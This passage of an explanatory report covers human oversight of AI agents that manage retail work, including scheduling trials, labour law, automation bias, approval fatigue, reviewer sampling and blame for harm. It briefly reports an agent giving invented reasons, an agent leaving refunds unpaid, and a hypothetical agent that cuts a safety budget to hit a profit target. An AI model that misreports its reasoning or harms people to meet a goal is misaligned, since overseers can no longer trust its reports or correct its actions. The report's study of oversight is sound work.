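Nearly two-thirds of the managers who use the tools had at least one concern about them. The most common, at 28%, was unclear accountability for wrong decisions. Twenty-seven percent said they could not follow the software's logic, and the same share said it did not protect workers' health adequately. A worker whose hours were cut would ask one of these managers for an explanation, but a manager who cannot follow the system's logic can only pass on the decision without justifying it.

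The survey also bears on the hope that managers will focus more on relationships. About 32% of managers said their job now required more social skill, such as listening and resolving conflicts, while 60% said it required more analytical skill. The tools therefore seem to have given many managers more data to interpret.

Workers might answer differently from managers. UNI Europa's *Algorithmic management*, a survey of about 1,400 European workers, reports in its headline that one in three are "left in the dark". UNI Europa is a trade union federation and its sample may not be typical, but the managers the OECD surveyed could not have revealed this problem, because they know which tools they use.

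### Steadier hours at Gap

Gap's shift-swapping app was part of an experiment on whether steadier hours would hurt a shop's results. Retailers commonly assume they would, because customer numbers vary and staffing has to follow. Typical scheduling software starts with sales or customer numbers from the same week a year earlier, adjusts them for trends and weather, and converts the result into hours of work. It gives full-time staff their hours first and divides the rest among many part-timers.

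Gap had already told all its American shops to publish rotas two weeks ahead and to stop using on-call shifts, which managers could cancel a few hours before they began. The researchers then picked 19 of 28 shops at random to go further, between November 2015 and August 2016. As well as introducing the app, managers in these shops tried to:

- keep the start and end times of shifts the same across the week;
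- give each employee the same shifts from week to week;
- offer a core group of part-timers a loose guarantee of at least 20 hours a week.

Some of these shops also received extra staff at fixed times, where the researchers expected this to raise sales.

*Doing Well by Doing Good*, the peer-reviewed analysis, compared all 19 shops with the other nine, regardless of how fully each of the 19 had carried out the changes. Sales rose by 3.3% and labour fell by 1.8%, so productivity rose by 5.1%. A shop that sells $50,000 of clothes a week with 400 hours of work sells $125 an hour, the average in the trial. Effects of this size would raise its weekly sales to $51,650 and cut its hours to 393, or about $131 an hour. Williams and colleagues had earlier put the rise in median sales at 7%, but the later, lower figure is safer.

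Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* attributes the labour saving to more effort and less lateness. Managers told the researchers that staff with fixed start times could catch the same bus every day. Experienced employees also knew where things were and were less likely to leave. A scheduling program that treats all workers as interchangeable does not account for these benefits.

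Changing customer numbers explained only 30% of the variation in weekly payroll hours, so most of the instability had other causes. Store managers blamed much of it on head office, which changed promotions, deliveries and executives' visits after the rota had gone out. One shop expected 250 boxes and got 11. A more accurate sales forecast would not have helped that manager, but an AI agent that planned deliveries and shifts together might have. If head office had an agent that could rewrite a promotion in seconds, schedules might well become less stable.

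Gap's software had not saved managers much time either, because they had to edit its schedules heavily. One manager of a medium-sized shop said that writing a rota took three to four hours before the trial and an hour and a half once shifts were stable.

The trial did not compare an AI with a person, and it changed several things at once. It is still good evidence that a schedule built to follow predicted demand as cheaply as possible can do worse on the very measures it was meant to improve. The fault lies in what the software minimises, so a firm can correct it. In the café example, the solver minimised the wage bill. Let k be the number of shift assignments that differ from last week's, and λ a price in pounds for each change. The solver can then minimise

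Σᵢ Σₛ cᵢxᵢₛ + λk

Five of the café's rotas cost £260. If λ is zero, the solver may pick a different one every week, but any λ above zero makes it pick the one closest to last week's, at no extra cost to the café. If a rota in another week would save £24 but change six assignments, the solver will choose it only if λ is below £4. The Gap trial suggests that λ should be above zero in shops like these, but doesn't show how far above.

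Workers gained in some ways but worked fewer hours. In the second quarter of 2016, when the programme was at its peak, staff in the 19 shops averaged 18.3 hours a week, compared with 19.9 in the others. About half of the part-timers wanted more hours, so some of the money Gap saved on labour was wages that its staff would have liked to earn.

At the end of the study, Gap shortened the notice period for schedules from two weeks to ten days, and HuffPost's *Steady Hours Boost Retail Worker Productivity And Sales, Study Finds* reported that the company had not committed to stable scheduling. A firm that uses an AI agent to write its rotas will not necessarily ask it for stable ones, even if they are more profitable.

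### Does trust need a human manager?

Ben Perreau, who runs a firm that sells leadership software, says in Quartz's *The rise of the AI 'algorithmic boss'* (2025) that once workers feel they report to a system, "trust and morale collapse quickly". The article offers no data for this. Experiments suggest the effect depends on what the system decides.

In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee asked people to read about a decision at work and rate how fair and trustworthy it was. Some people were told that a manager had made the decision, and the rest were told that an algorithm had. The two groups gave similar ratings when the decision was about assigning tasks or setting schedules. When it was about hiring or evaluating performance, the people told about an algorithm found the decision less fair, trusted it less and felt worse about it. They thought these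 tasks needed human skills, and some found it demeaning for a machine to judge a person.

The participants were reacting to short written stories, and their own pay and shifts were not at stake. The study also predates chatbots that can hold a conversation about a complaint, so the dividing line may have moved. But the finding fits the little evidence there is from real workplaces. Felix Carson praised Luna for its flexibility about time off, which is a scheduling matter.

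Companies often try to win trust by explaining their algorithms. Lee and colleagues tested this approach in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), in which small groups used an algorithm to divide goods among themselves. Telling people which standard of fairness the algorithm followed did not make the result seem fairer. Showing them how it had reached the result had mixed effects, and some people thought the result less fair afterwards. People consistently saw the outcome as fairer when the group could discuss and change the division.

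The experiment suggests that firms will be disappointed if they explain a decision to workers but give them no way to change it. However, dividing goods in a laboratory is very different from a dismissal, and changing a result together is not quite the same as appealing to a superior. Gap's app gave staff a way to change scheduling decisions without involving a manager. In the survey after the trial, 75% of staff in the shops with the new practices said they had input into which days they worked, compared with 66% in the other shops.

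The claim that trust must stay a human job is therefore too broad if it includes rotas. It is more convincing for decisions that judge a person, such as an appraisal or a dismissal, where people seem to want a human judge even if the machine is more consistent. Lawmakers have begun to require a human judge for those decisions.

### What the law requires a person to do

These are the main rules and proposals in the European Union and California.

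| Rule | Whom it covers | What a person has to do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Anyone facing a fully automated decision with serious effects | Take a real part in the decision; where the law allows full automation by contract or consent, step in if the individual asks | In force since 2018 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | People who work through platforms such as delivery apps | Make every decision to suspend or dismiss; explain and review decisions on request | Due in national law by 2 December 2026 |
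| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Job applicants and workers | Oversee the system, with the training and authority to overrule or stop it | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| California's Senate Bill 7 | Workers in California | Review the evidence before a dismissal that relies mainly on software | Vetoed in October 2025 |
| California's privacy regulations | Workers at larger businesses | Understand the output, weigh other information and have the power to change the decision | Firms must comply from January 2027 |

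The data protection rule currently has the most force. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber almost €825 million for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's systems suspended drivers they flagged for possible fraud or low customer ratings, and the regulator found that persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," the regulator's deputy chair said in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

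Uber has appealed. It denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and says the suspensions were usually brief, according to a news report carried by Euronext. The case is still unresolved eight years after the first incidents.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, and name a contact person who can discuss it with the worker. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply in writing. These rights to reasons and review also cover decisions that software only supported, so a platform can't avoid them by having an employee give the final approval.

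The directive also requires that the people overseeing the system have the competence, training and authority to override it, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for overriding it. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how automated decisions affect its workers and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. It may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or collect any data while they are off duty.

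Only four of the 27 member states met the directive's 2 December deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Simet and Bacciarelli had listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia the day before, and the fourth appears to be Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft. Because a directive binds governments, a courier in Berlin generally can't enforce it against a private company until Germany passes its own law.

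Most shop workers would gain nothing even then. The directive covers only services that a customer requests and a platform provides at least partly at a distance, through an app or website, so a chain of shops that uses an AI scheduler falls outside it. Germany does not plan to extend its law beyond platform work, according to Eurofound (2026). The president of the European Commission has called for a separate initiative on algorithmic management, which might cover more workers.

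The AI Act applies to ordinary employers. It classes AI as high-risk if they use it to recruit staff, decide on promotion or dismissal, monitor and evaluate performance, or allocate tasks according to individual behaviour or personal traits. A scheduling program that fills shifts by cost and availability may therefore fall outside the high-risk category, while one that gives the best hours to the fastest sellers probably falls within it.

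An employer must tell workers before it starts using a high-risk system and must appoint people to oversee it. Those people need to understand the system's limits and guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They must be able to disregard its output or stop it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Since February 2025, employers have been banned from using AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons.

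California came close to a general rule in 2025, when its legislature passed Senate Bill 7, which supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act. The bill would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss anyone. If they relied mainly on software, a human reviewer would have had to examine its output and gather other relevant evidence, such as personnel files or colleagues' accounts. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October, objecting that it was too broad and that its notice requirements covered even harmless tools. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, introduced a successor, Senate Bill 947, in 2026.

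California's privacy regulator has written rules on automated decisions that cover hiring, pay, work assignments and dismissal. From 1 January 2027, a business that lets software make such a decision without human involvement must tell workers beforehand and explain the decision if they ask. In many cases it must also let them opt out or appeal to a person.

A firm avoids these duties if a person is properly involved, meaning they know how to interpret the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A store manager who approves 75 shifts without reading them would not meet that standard, although her approval would look the same in the firm's records as a careful one.

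## Can people check operations they no longer run?

A store manager who reads all 75 shifts before she approves them can still miss a bad rota if she has not written one herself for two years. Engineers knew this problem from factories and aircraft decades before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about industrial plants that run around the clock, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process can add to the problems with its human operators rather than solve them.

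### What operators lose when a machine takes over

Designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can. The operators keep whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of hard tasks. They also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system is harder than running the plant by hand used to be. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching a screen may no longer be good at running the plant. He also takes over when something has gone wrong and he needs more skill than usual. People recall best what they use often, and Bainbridge thought that they learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift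 to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator responding to an alarm has to act without that preparation.

The store manager learned most of what she knows about scheduling from rotas that went wrong. She knows whose last bus leaves at ten and which two people shouldn't close the store together. After she has spent two years approving an agent's rotas, half the staff may be new, and she will never have written a rota for them. If the agent fails on the Friday before Christmas, she has to write the hardest rota of the year with no recent practice.

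Watching is no easier, because even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display where little happens for more than about half an hour, according to the studies of attention that Bainbridge cites. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. They can also click "approve" without taking in what they are approving. A firm usually installs a machine because it decides faster or better than the operator, who then can't verify its reasoning and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. The store manager, for example, can see whether a rota looks workable but cannot confirm that it is the best one possible.

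A good automatic system may also hide a problem by compensating for it. An agent that moves stock between shops to cover one supplier's late deliveries could keep every shelf full for weeks while the supplier goes out of business. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

A chain of shops is only partly comparable to a chemical plant, because hardly any rota decisions have to be made within seconds, and the manager can phone someone or search the records first. She can also ask an agent for its reasons, but the answer may be false, as Claudius's invented meeting with security shows. The loss of knowledge applies to shops too, though Bainbridge argued this from other people's studies and did not measure it herself.

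One of Bainbridge's remedies was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. The equivalent for the store manager might be to write one rota in eight herself. If the agent's drafts save her two hours a week, she would lose two of the 16 hours she would otherwise save over eight weeks, which seems a small loss. Bainbridge recommended simulators where operators could not practise on the real process.

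Early automated plants could manage without practice in manual control because former manual operators monitored them. Bainbridge worried that these plants were "riding on" those operators' skills, which later generations would not have. Firms that adopt agents today are in much the same position, since their area managers once wrote rotas and argued over budgets. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training. A finance director will find that hard to accept, because a system that hardly ever fails provides no obvious reason to pay for training.

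### Better AI, less attention

Automation bias also affects people who still have the skill. They may accept a wrong recommendation, or overlook a problem because the software did not flag it. For example, the junior accountants, in their ordinary work, followed the software's suggestions even when its stated confidence was low.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people pay less attention as the AI gets better. He hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform and gave each of them 44 CVs for a software engineering job. They had to choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He had built the CVs from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew how good each candidate was. The recruiters earned their usual rate, about $40 an hour on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

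He randomly assigned the recruiters to work alone or with one of three AIs, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. They judged four CVs alone and eight with their AI if they had one, and learned after each whether they were right. The results come from the remaining 32 CVs and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| Help the recruiter had | Accuracy of the AI alone | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' correct decisions | Time per CV |
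|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| Weaker AI | about 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| Better AI | about 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Nearly perfect AI | over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

There is strong evidence that recruiters paid more attention when their AI was weaker. They spent about ten seconds longer on each CV than recruiters with the better AI, far more than chance would explain. The evidence that they were also more accurate, which is the finding people usually repeat, is less certain. When answers were scored simply as right or wrong, the two groups were too close to tell apart. The group with the weaker AI scored higher only on a ten-point scale that also took account of recruiters' confidence, and that difference was at the edge of statistical significance.

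Recruiters with the better AI were right 74% of the time, but would have been right about 85% of the time if they had accepted all its answers. They overruled it on roughly 26 CVs in every 100. To end up 11 points below the AI, they must have been wrong on about 18 of those and right on about eight. They disagreed with the AI fairly often, but did not spend the time to find out when they should. Recruiters with the weaker AI overruled it on nearly half the CVs and were about as accurate as it would have been alone.

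Dell'Acqua explains the loss of attention with a model in which checking is a cost that people avoid when they can. The AI gives each candidate a score s between 0 and 1. Its precision is a, where 1 means useless, and p is the share of candidates who are good. The probability that a candidate with score s is good is then

P = sᵃ⁻¹p / (sᵃ⁻¹p + (1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹(1 − p))

Let C be the effort of checking, as a fraction of the value of a correct decision. The recruiter checks only if P is between C and 1 − C, where the AI's score leaves real doubt. Suppose half of the candidates are good, C is 0.2 and the score is 0.7. With a precision of 2, P is 70% and the recruiter checks. With a precision of 4, P is 93%, so the recruiter accepts the candidate without checking and is wrong 7% of the time. The model assumes that checking always reveals the truth, so the recruiter makes no mistakes with the weaker AI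 in this case. This assumption overstates reviewers' accuracy, since real recruiters working alone were wrong on more than a quarter of the CVs.

Dell'Acqua concludes that firms may sometimes get better results from a less accurate AI. Based on his figures, another option may be to let the AI with 85% accuracy decide alone. A firm may still want a recruiter involved, because applicants tailor their CVs to fool software and the law may require a person to take a real part in hiring. Dell'Acqua also suggests stronger incentives, but the possible bonus was already about half an hour's pay.

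### When overriding the software makes money

Firms usually let managers override software because managers may have information the software lacks. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), by Kesavan and Kushwaha, tested this reasoning at a car parts retailer, where merchants could override software recommendations about which products to drop. On average their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

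The average combines two opposite effects. Merchants did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. This is probably because the software learns from past sales, and a new part has few. A merchant can hear from local garages that a certain car has started to need new brakes months before the sales records show it. For a part that has sold steadily for ten years, the records contain nearly everything worth knowing, and the merchant's judgment mostly reflects attachment or habit.

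Banning all overrides would therefore have lost some profit, as did allowing all of them. The chain of 40 shops could let store managers change orders for new products freely, but ask for a reason when they change an order for a mature product such as washing powder. A manager might know that the school opposite closes next month, which no sales history shows. Once the manager has typed that in, the system can use it too.

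Removing people has gone badly in some well-known cases. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's *Believing in Analytics* mentions a textbook that pricing algorithms pushed to $23 million, and a fault that priced thousands of products at £0.01 and cost some small sellers up to £100,000. Anyone who looked at those prices would have stopped them, but so would a fixed price limit. Some large retailers use both algorithms and managers. At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, algorithms price most products while managers monitor them and can step in, according to Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues.

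### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone, using 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To pool studies that used different scoring, it expressed every result as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two groups' average scores in standard deviations.

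People with AI did considerably better than people without it (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). A firm that only compares its staff's performance before and after they get an AI will see the improvement but may never learn that the AI alone would have done better.

Adding the AI improved results when people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but adding people worsened results when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments that shows both patterns with the same design and equally accurate AIs.

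| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. People who could barely tell fake reviews from real ones also couldn't tell when the AI was wrong. This would also explain why recruiters who were right 72% of the time alone made poor use of an AI that was right 85% of the time.

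Showing people how confident the AI was and having it explain its answer are popular remedies, but neither made a measurable difference. The type of task mattered more. Combinations of people and AI lost accuracy when people chose between fixed options, as a manager does when she approves or rejects a purchase. They seemed to gain when people produced open-ended work, such as text or images, but there were too few of these experiments to be sure.

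All of these experiments used AI that is now outdated. Models have improved so much since then that cases in which the AI is better alone have presumably become more common, and in those cases a human reviewer lowered accuracy. However, the experiments scored people only on the task the researchers had set and gave them little or no more information than the AI had. They therefore could not measure what a manager contributes when she knows something the AI does not, such as that a school is about to close. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work between them in advance, too few to show whether that is better.

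The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a newer, more encouraging study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups of people and AI models together were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because people and models made different errors, which tended to cancel out.

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If all three make the same errors, the vote is right only 80% of the time. Seymour Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, and their errors were closer to shared than independent.

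Pooling several diagnoses is different from asking one person to approve a machine's answer. The retail chain could imitate pooling by having a store manager write down her own sales forecast before she sees the agent's, then looking into the weeks when the two differ widely. This uses some of the time the agent was supposed to save, so it makes sense for the Christmas rota but probably not for every week.

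### What people do when an agent asks for approval

An agent that takes dozens of steps can ask for approval at each one. The best data on how people respond comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that users change how they supervise it as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so more than 40% of the time. Meanwhile, the share of turns in which they interrupted the agent rose from about 5% to 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

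Users thus moved from approving actions towards monitoring them. Anthropic interprets the extra interruptions as a sign that experienced users keep watching and have a better sense of when to step in. That may be right, but the figures don't measure whether users interrupt at the right moments. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical details or corrections, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so some users may simply have changed a setting they never liked.

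Across Anthropic's business customers, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of an agent's actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. The agent partly made up for this by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, though nobody checked whether it asked the right ones. Nearly half of the business activity was software engineering, where a programmer can usually test code within minutes, while a store manager may have to wait days to find out whether a rota works.

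Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives more direct evidence that approval can become a habit. Users accepted 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. Most requests are harmless, so that figure is weak evidence on its own. The company therefore hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

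Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, and the company made it the default for most individual and team customers in place of the requests. Anthropic was testing its own product and had reason to want this result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But even if real users blocked three times as many of these commands as the testers did, they would still let more than half through.

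The same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented before it started work. Users see a plan once, in ordinary language, while they still have an opinion about what should happen. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a user may reject a plan over taste. Still, it suggests that a store manager would pay more attention to one question about how to staff the bank holiday than to 75 separate shifts. She would then need another way to catch a single bad shift within a good plan.

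### How much can one reviewer see?

Most of this research is about how well people judge the decisions they see. In a chain of 40 shops, the bigger problem may be that people see very few of the decisions being made. The figures below are illustrative.

Suppose agents make 60 decisions a day in each shop, covering orders, shift changes, markdowns, refunds and repairs. That is 2,400 a day. A reviewer who spends six hours on them, at two minutes each, sees 180, or 7.5%. If 1% of all decisions are bad, there are 24 bad ones a day. Let B be the number of bad decisions, q the share of them that ends up in front of the reviewer, and r the share of those that she recognises. She catches

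B × q × r

With a random sample, q is 7.5%. If she recognises 70% of the bad decisions she sees, she catches about 1.3 of the 24 made each day (24 × 0.075 × 0.7), and the other 22 or 23 go ahead.

Suppose software ranks decisions by risk, and the 180 riskiest include 60% of the bad ones. The same reviewer, working the same hours, now catches about ten bad decisions a day (24 × 0.6 × 0.7). Even a perfect reviewer would catch only 1.8 a day from the random sample, so improving her skill could not help as much.

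| Bad decisions caught per day | Recognises 70% | Recognises 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 180 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| The 180 riskiest | 10.1 | 2.0 |

The right-hand column shows how much depends on the 70%, which is an assumption and perhaps a generous one. A risk flag may help here too, by giving the reviewer more reason to stay alert. In a random sample, 99 out of 100 decisions are fine, and she soon expects the next one to be fine. In the flagged group, about one in 12 is bad.

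Reviewing every decision would take 80 hours a day, the work of more than 13 people, and the chain has five area managers. A reviewer could instead work faster. At 30 seconds per decision, she would see 720 a day and catch more bad ones than before, as long as she still recognised at least 17.5% of the bad ones she saw. Whether she could do so depends on the kind of decision. Thirty seconds is enough to notice an order for 120 eggs in a café without a stove, but not to find out whether a supplier's price is fair.

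The obvious ways to flag decisions can each miss some that need checking. A threshold of £500 would let through a £90 order for the baby formula that may be contaminated. A flag for unusual decisions would have missed most of Luna's leave approvals, because Luna approved every request. If the agent reports how risky its own decisions are, it may be confident about the very ones it has misunderstood.

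A chain that reviews only flagged decisions also never learns about the bad decisions that go unflagged. In this example, the 2,220 decisions a day that nobody reviews include 9.6 bad ones. If the reviewer spends an extra hour checking 30 of them at random, she finds a bad one about every 11 days. This does little to protect the shops directly, but over a year it would give the operations director a rough idea of how many bad decisions get through.

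If the agents improve until only 0.1% of decisions are bad, the random sample contains a bad one about every five or six working days, and the reviewer catches one about every eight working days. The shops are much safer than before, but the problem Bainbridge described returns: the reviewer now gets so little practice that she is unlikely to keep catching 70% of the bad decisions she checks.

### Checking as the scarce input

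In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build an economic theory on this imbalance. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most kinds of work.) They compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. More computing power and accumulated data keep lowering the cost of automation, but verification takes human time and experience, which grow slowly if at all. As the gap between the two costs widens, firms can have ever more work done than anyone can afford to check, and the capacity to check becomes the limit on useful output.

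Tasks fall into four groups, depending on how hard they are to automate and how hard they are to check. Reordering washing powder is easy to automate and to check, so firms can hand it over safely. People keep doing the work that is hard to automate, whether or not it is easy to check. Catalini and colleagues worry about tasks that are easy to automate but very hard to check. One example might be an AI agent's negotiations with 50 suppliers over a year. Each message looks reasonable, but nobody will know for months whether the agent has made the supply chain dependent on a supplier that is about to fail.

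They argue that firms will often find it profitable to skip the checking, because others bear part of the harm. Suppose, again for illustration, that the reviewer costs £18 an hour. Checking all 2,400 decisions costs £1,440 a day and catches 70% of the 24 bad ones, which comes to about £86 for each one caught. If an average bad decision costs the chain £60, full checking loses the chain money. If it also costs staff and customers £60, in lost wages or spoiled food for example, the total harm is £120 and full checking is worthwhile overall. But the chain has no financial reason to do it unless the law or its customers make it pay for the rest of the harm. Checking only the 180 riskiest decisions costs £108 a day, or about £11 for each bad one caught, so a self-interested chain would do that.

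This is a theory, and Catalini and colleagues do not measure how fast the cost of checking falls in any real firm. That cost can fall a good deal. For example, a program can instantly confirm that 3,000 shifts comply with the legal rest period, a check that a person once did with a calendar. The theory applies best to questions for which nobody can write down a test, such as whether a refit is worth the money or whether an employee deserves another chance.

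Catalini and colleagues warn that using one AI to check another is a tempting shortcut that creates false confidence, since the two may share blind spots. Anthropic's test is evidence against the strongest version of this warning, because its automatic check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. But those commands were plainly dangerous to anyone who read them carefully, and it is less clear how well such a check handles mistakes that look like sensible decisions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reported in December that recent models are becoming harder to monitor.

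The number of people able to check may also shrink. Catalini and colleagues describe a "Missing Junior Loop", in which a firm that automates routine work stops producing the experts it will later need as checkers, because people become experts by doing that work. Experienced staff add to the shortage when they write down what they know to train the systems that replace them. This argument extends Bainbridge's worry about later generations from control rooms to offices.

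The chain might notice this only after several years. Its current area managers can quickly spot a bad rota or an inflated repair request because they have written both. If agents do all of that work from now on, an assistant manager promoted in 2032 will have approved thousands of rotas without ever writing one. Catalini and colleagues hope that AI can provide realistic practice and train people faster than the old apprenticeship did. Such practice would work well for problems a chain has already had, but Bainbridge's caution about simulators still applies to problems it has not had. Trainers cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so they can teach only general ways to approach one.

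## Who is to blame when an AI manager's decision does harm?

When a fault that nobody foresaw injures someone, people will want to know who was to blame. Philosophers have argued for two decades over whether such harm can occur without anyone being to blame.

Suppose the operations director of the 40-shop chain asks an AI agent to raise each shop's profit by £6,000 over the winter quarter and lets it revise the shops' budgets. In one shop, the agent cuts £2,400 from the safety budget by cancelling non-slip mats and the servicing of the freezer drains. It correctly notes that nobody has slipped there for three years. The store manager accepts the new budget, which has 60 lines. In February a drain blocks, water spreads across an aisle, and a customer falls and breaks her hip.

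Nothing malfunctioned. Suppose the cut raises the chance of such a fall that winter from 1% to 4%, and a fall costs the chain £40,000 in compensation. The cut then adds £1,200 to the chain's expected costs and saves it £2,400. If a fall does £100,000 of harm in all, including pain and lost earnings that the chain never pays for, the cut adds £3,000 of expected harm. That is more than the cut saves, so it was wrong even though it was profitable for the chain.

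### The argument that nobody is to blame

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) begins with who is responsible for what ordinary machines do. A manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, and an operator who uses it as specified takes over control of it and responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is responsible.

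A machine that learns during use has no fixed specification. Matthias imagines a lift system in an office tower that learns traffic patterns by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. In premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

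1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and knew enough to foresee it.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine may have neither the control nor the foresight.
3. Nobody can sensibly blame the machine.
4. Some harms that learning machines cause therefore have no one to blame.

Matthias largely assumes the third premise. He thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic, so morality and the law will have to deal with the gap somehow.

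### How much did the director have to foresee?

The director didn't predict this cut in this shop, but people don't normally require that much foresight before they blame someone. A driver who puts off repairing his brakes is to blame if he hits someone, even though he couldn't have predicted whom. The director only needed to foresee that an agent with a profit target and power over the safety budget might cut that budget. Anyone who had read about Claude Opus 5's unpaid refunds in the vending simulation could have guessed this. She also had control, since one sentence in her instructions would have protected the money.

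The argument fails in this case because it depends on a standard of foresight so strict that hardly anyone would accept it. By the ordinary standard, the director is to blame.

Matthias anticipates part of this objection, saying that statistics about how often a machine performs well do not guarantee against errors, and so do not settle who is responsible for one. But the director can learn from those statistics what risk she is taking, and people often blame others for taking risks. She can also find out more than the owner of Matthias's lift could. An agent's notes change during use, but the language model inside it usually doesn't, so the chain could have run the model on last year's budgets first, much as Andon Labs replayed its dismissal case.

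The company that supplied the agent may know that its model pursues targets too hard, but it knows nothing about this shop's drains. The store manager could have stopped the cut, but she had 60 lines to read and had been told, correctly, that nobody had slipped in three years.

A responsibility gap is more plausible if everyone was careful. Suppose the director forbids safety cuts, tests the agent on old budgets and has someone check a sample of its decisions. The agent leaves the safety budget alone but switches to a cheaper floor cleaner, missing a warning on page nine of the data sheet that the cleaner makes wet tiles slippery. It is hard to name anyone who acted badly in this case.

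Christian List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) uses a definition of a responsibility gap from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A gap exists when something that can act, but isn't fit to bear responsibility, does a thing for which no one else is fully responsible, and for which a normal person would have been fully responsible had they done it. By this definition, the harm here might be a responsibility gap rather than an accident like a lightning strike, which has no human equivalent. A human buyer who skipped page nine would deserve some blame.

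### Answering for the choice to delegate

A common reply is that somebody decided to use the AI and is answerable for that decision. According to List, a person can be responsible for what an AI does by knowingly operating it, authorising its use or designing it. The director authorised the agent, the supplier designed it, and the store manager operated it only in a limited sense. List does not think the AI's unpredictability alone excuses any of them.

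Kiener (2025) goes further and argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, because many people are responsible for the harm. That seems right for the safety cut. But five people who are each partly to blame can all blame one another, which is Bovens's problem of many hands.

The reply is less helpful in the case of the floor cleaner. The director can explain well why she delegated purchasing and how she tested the agent, but this accounts only for her choice, not for the customer's injury. List compares this with parents, who do a great deal to shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults.

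### Blaming the company

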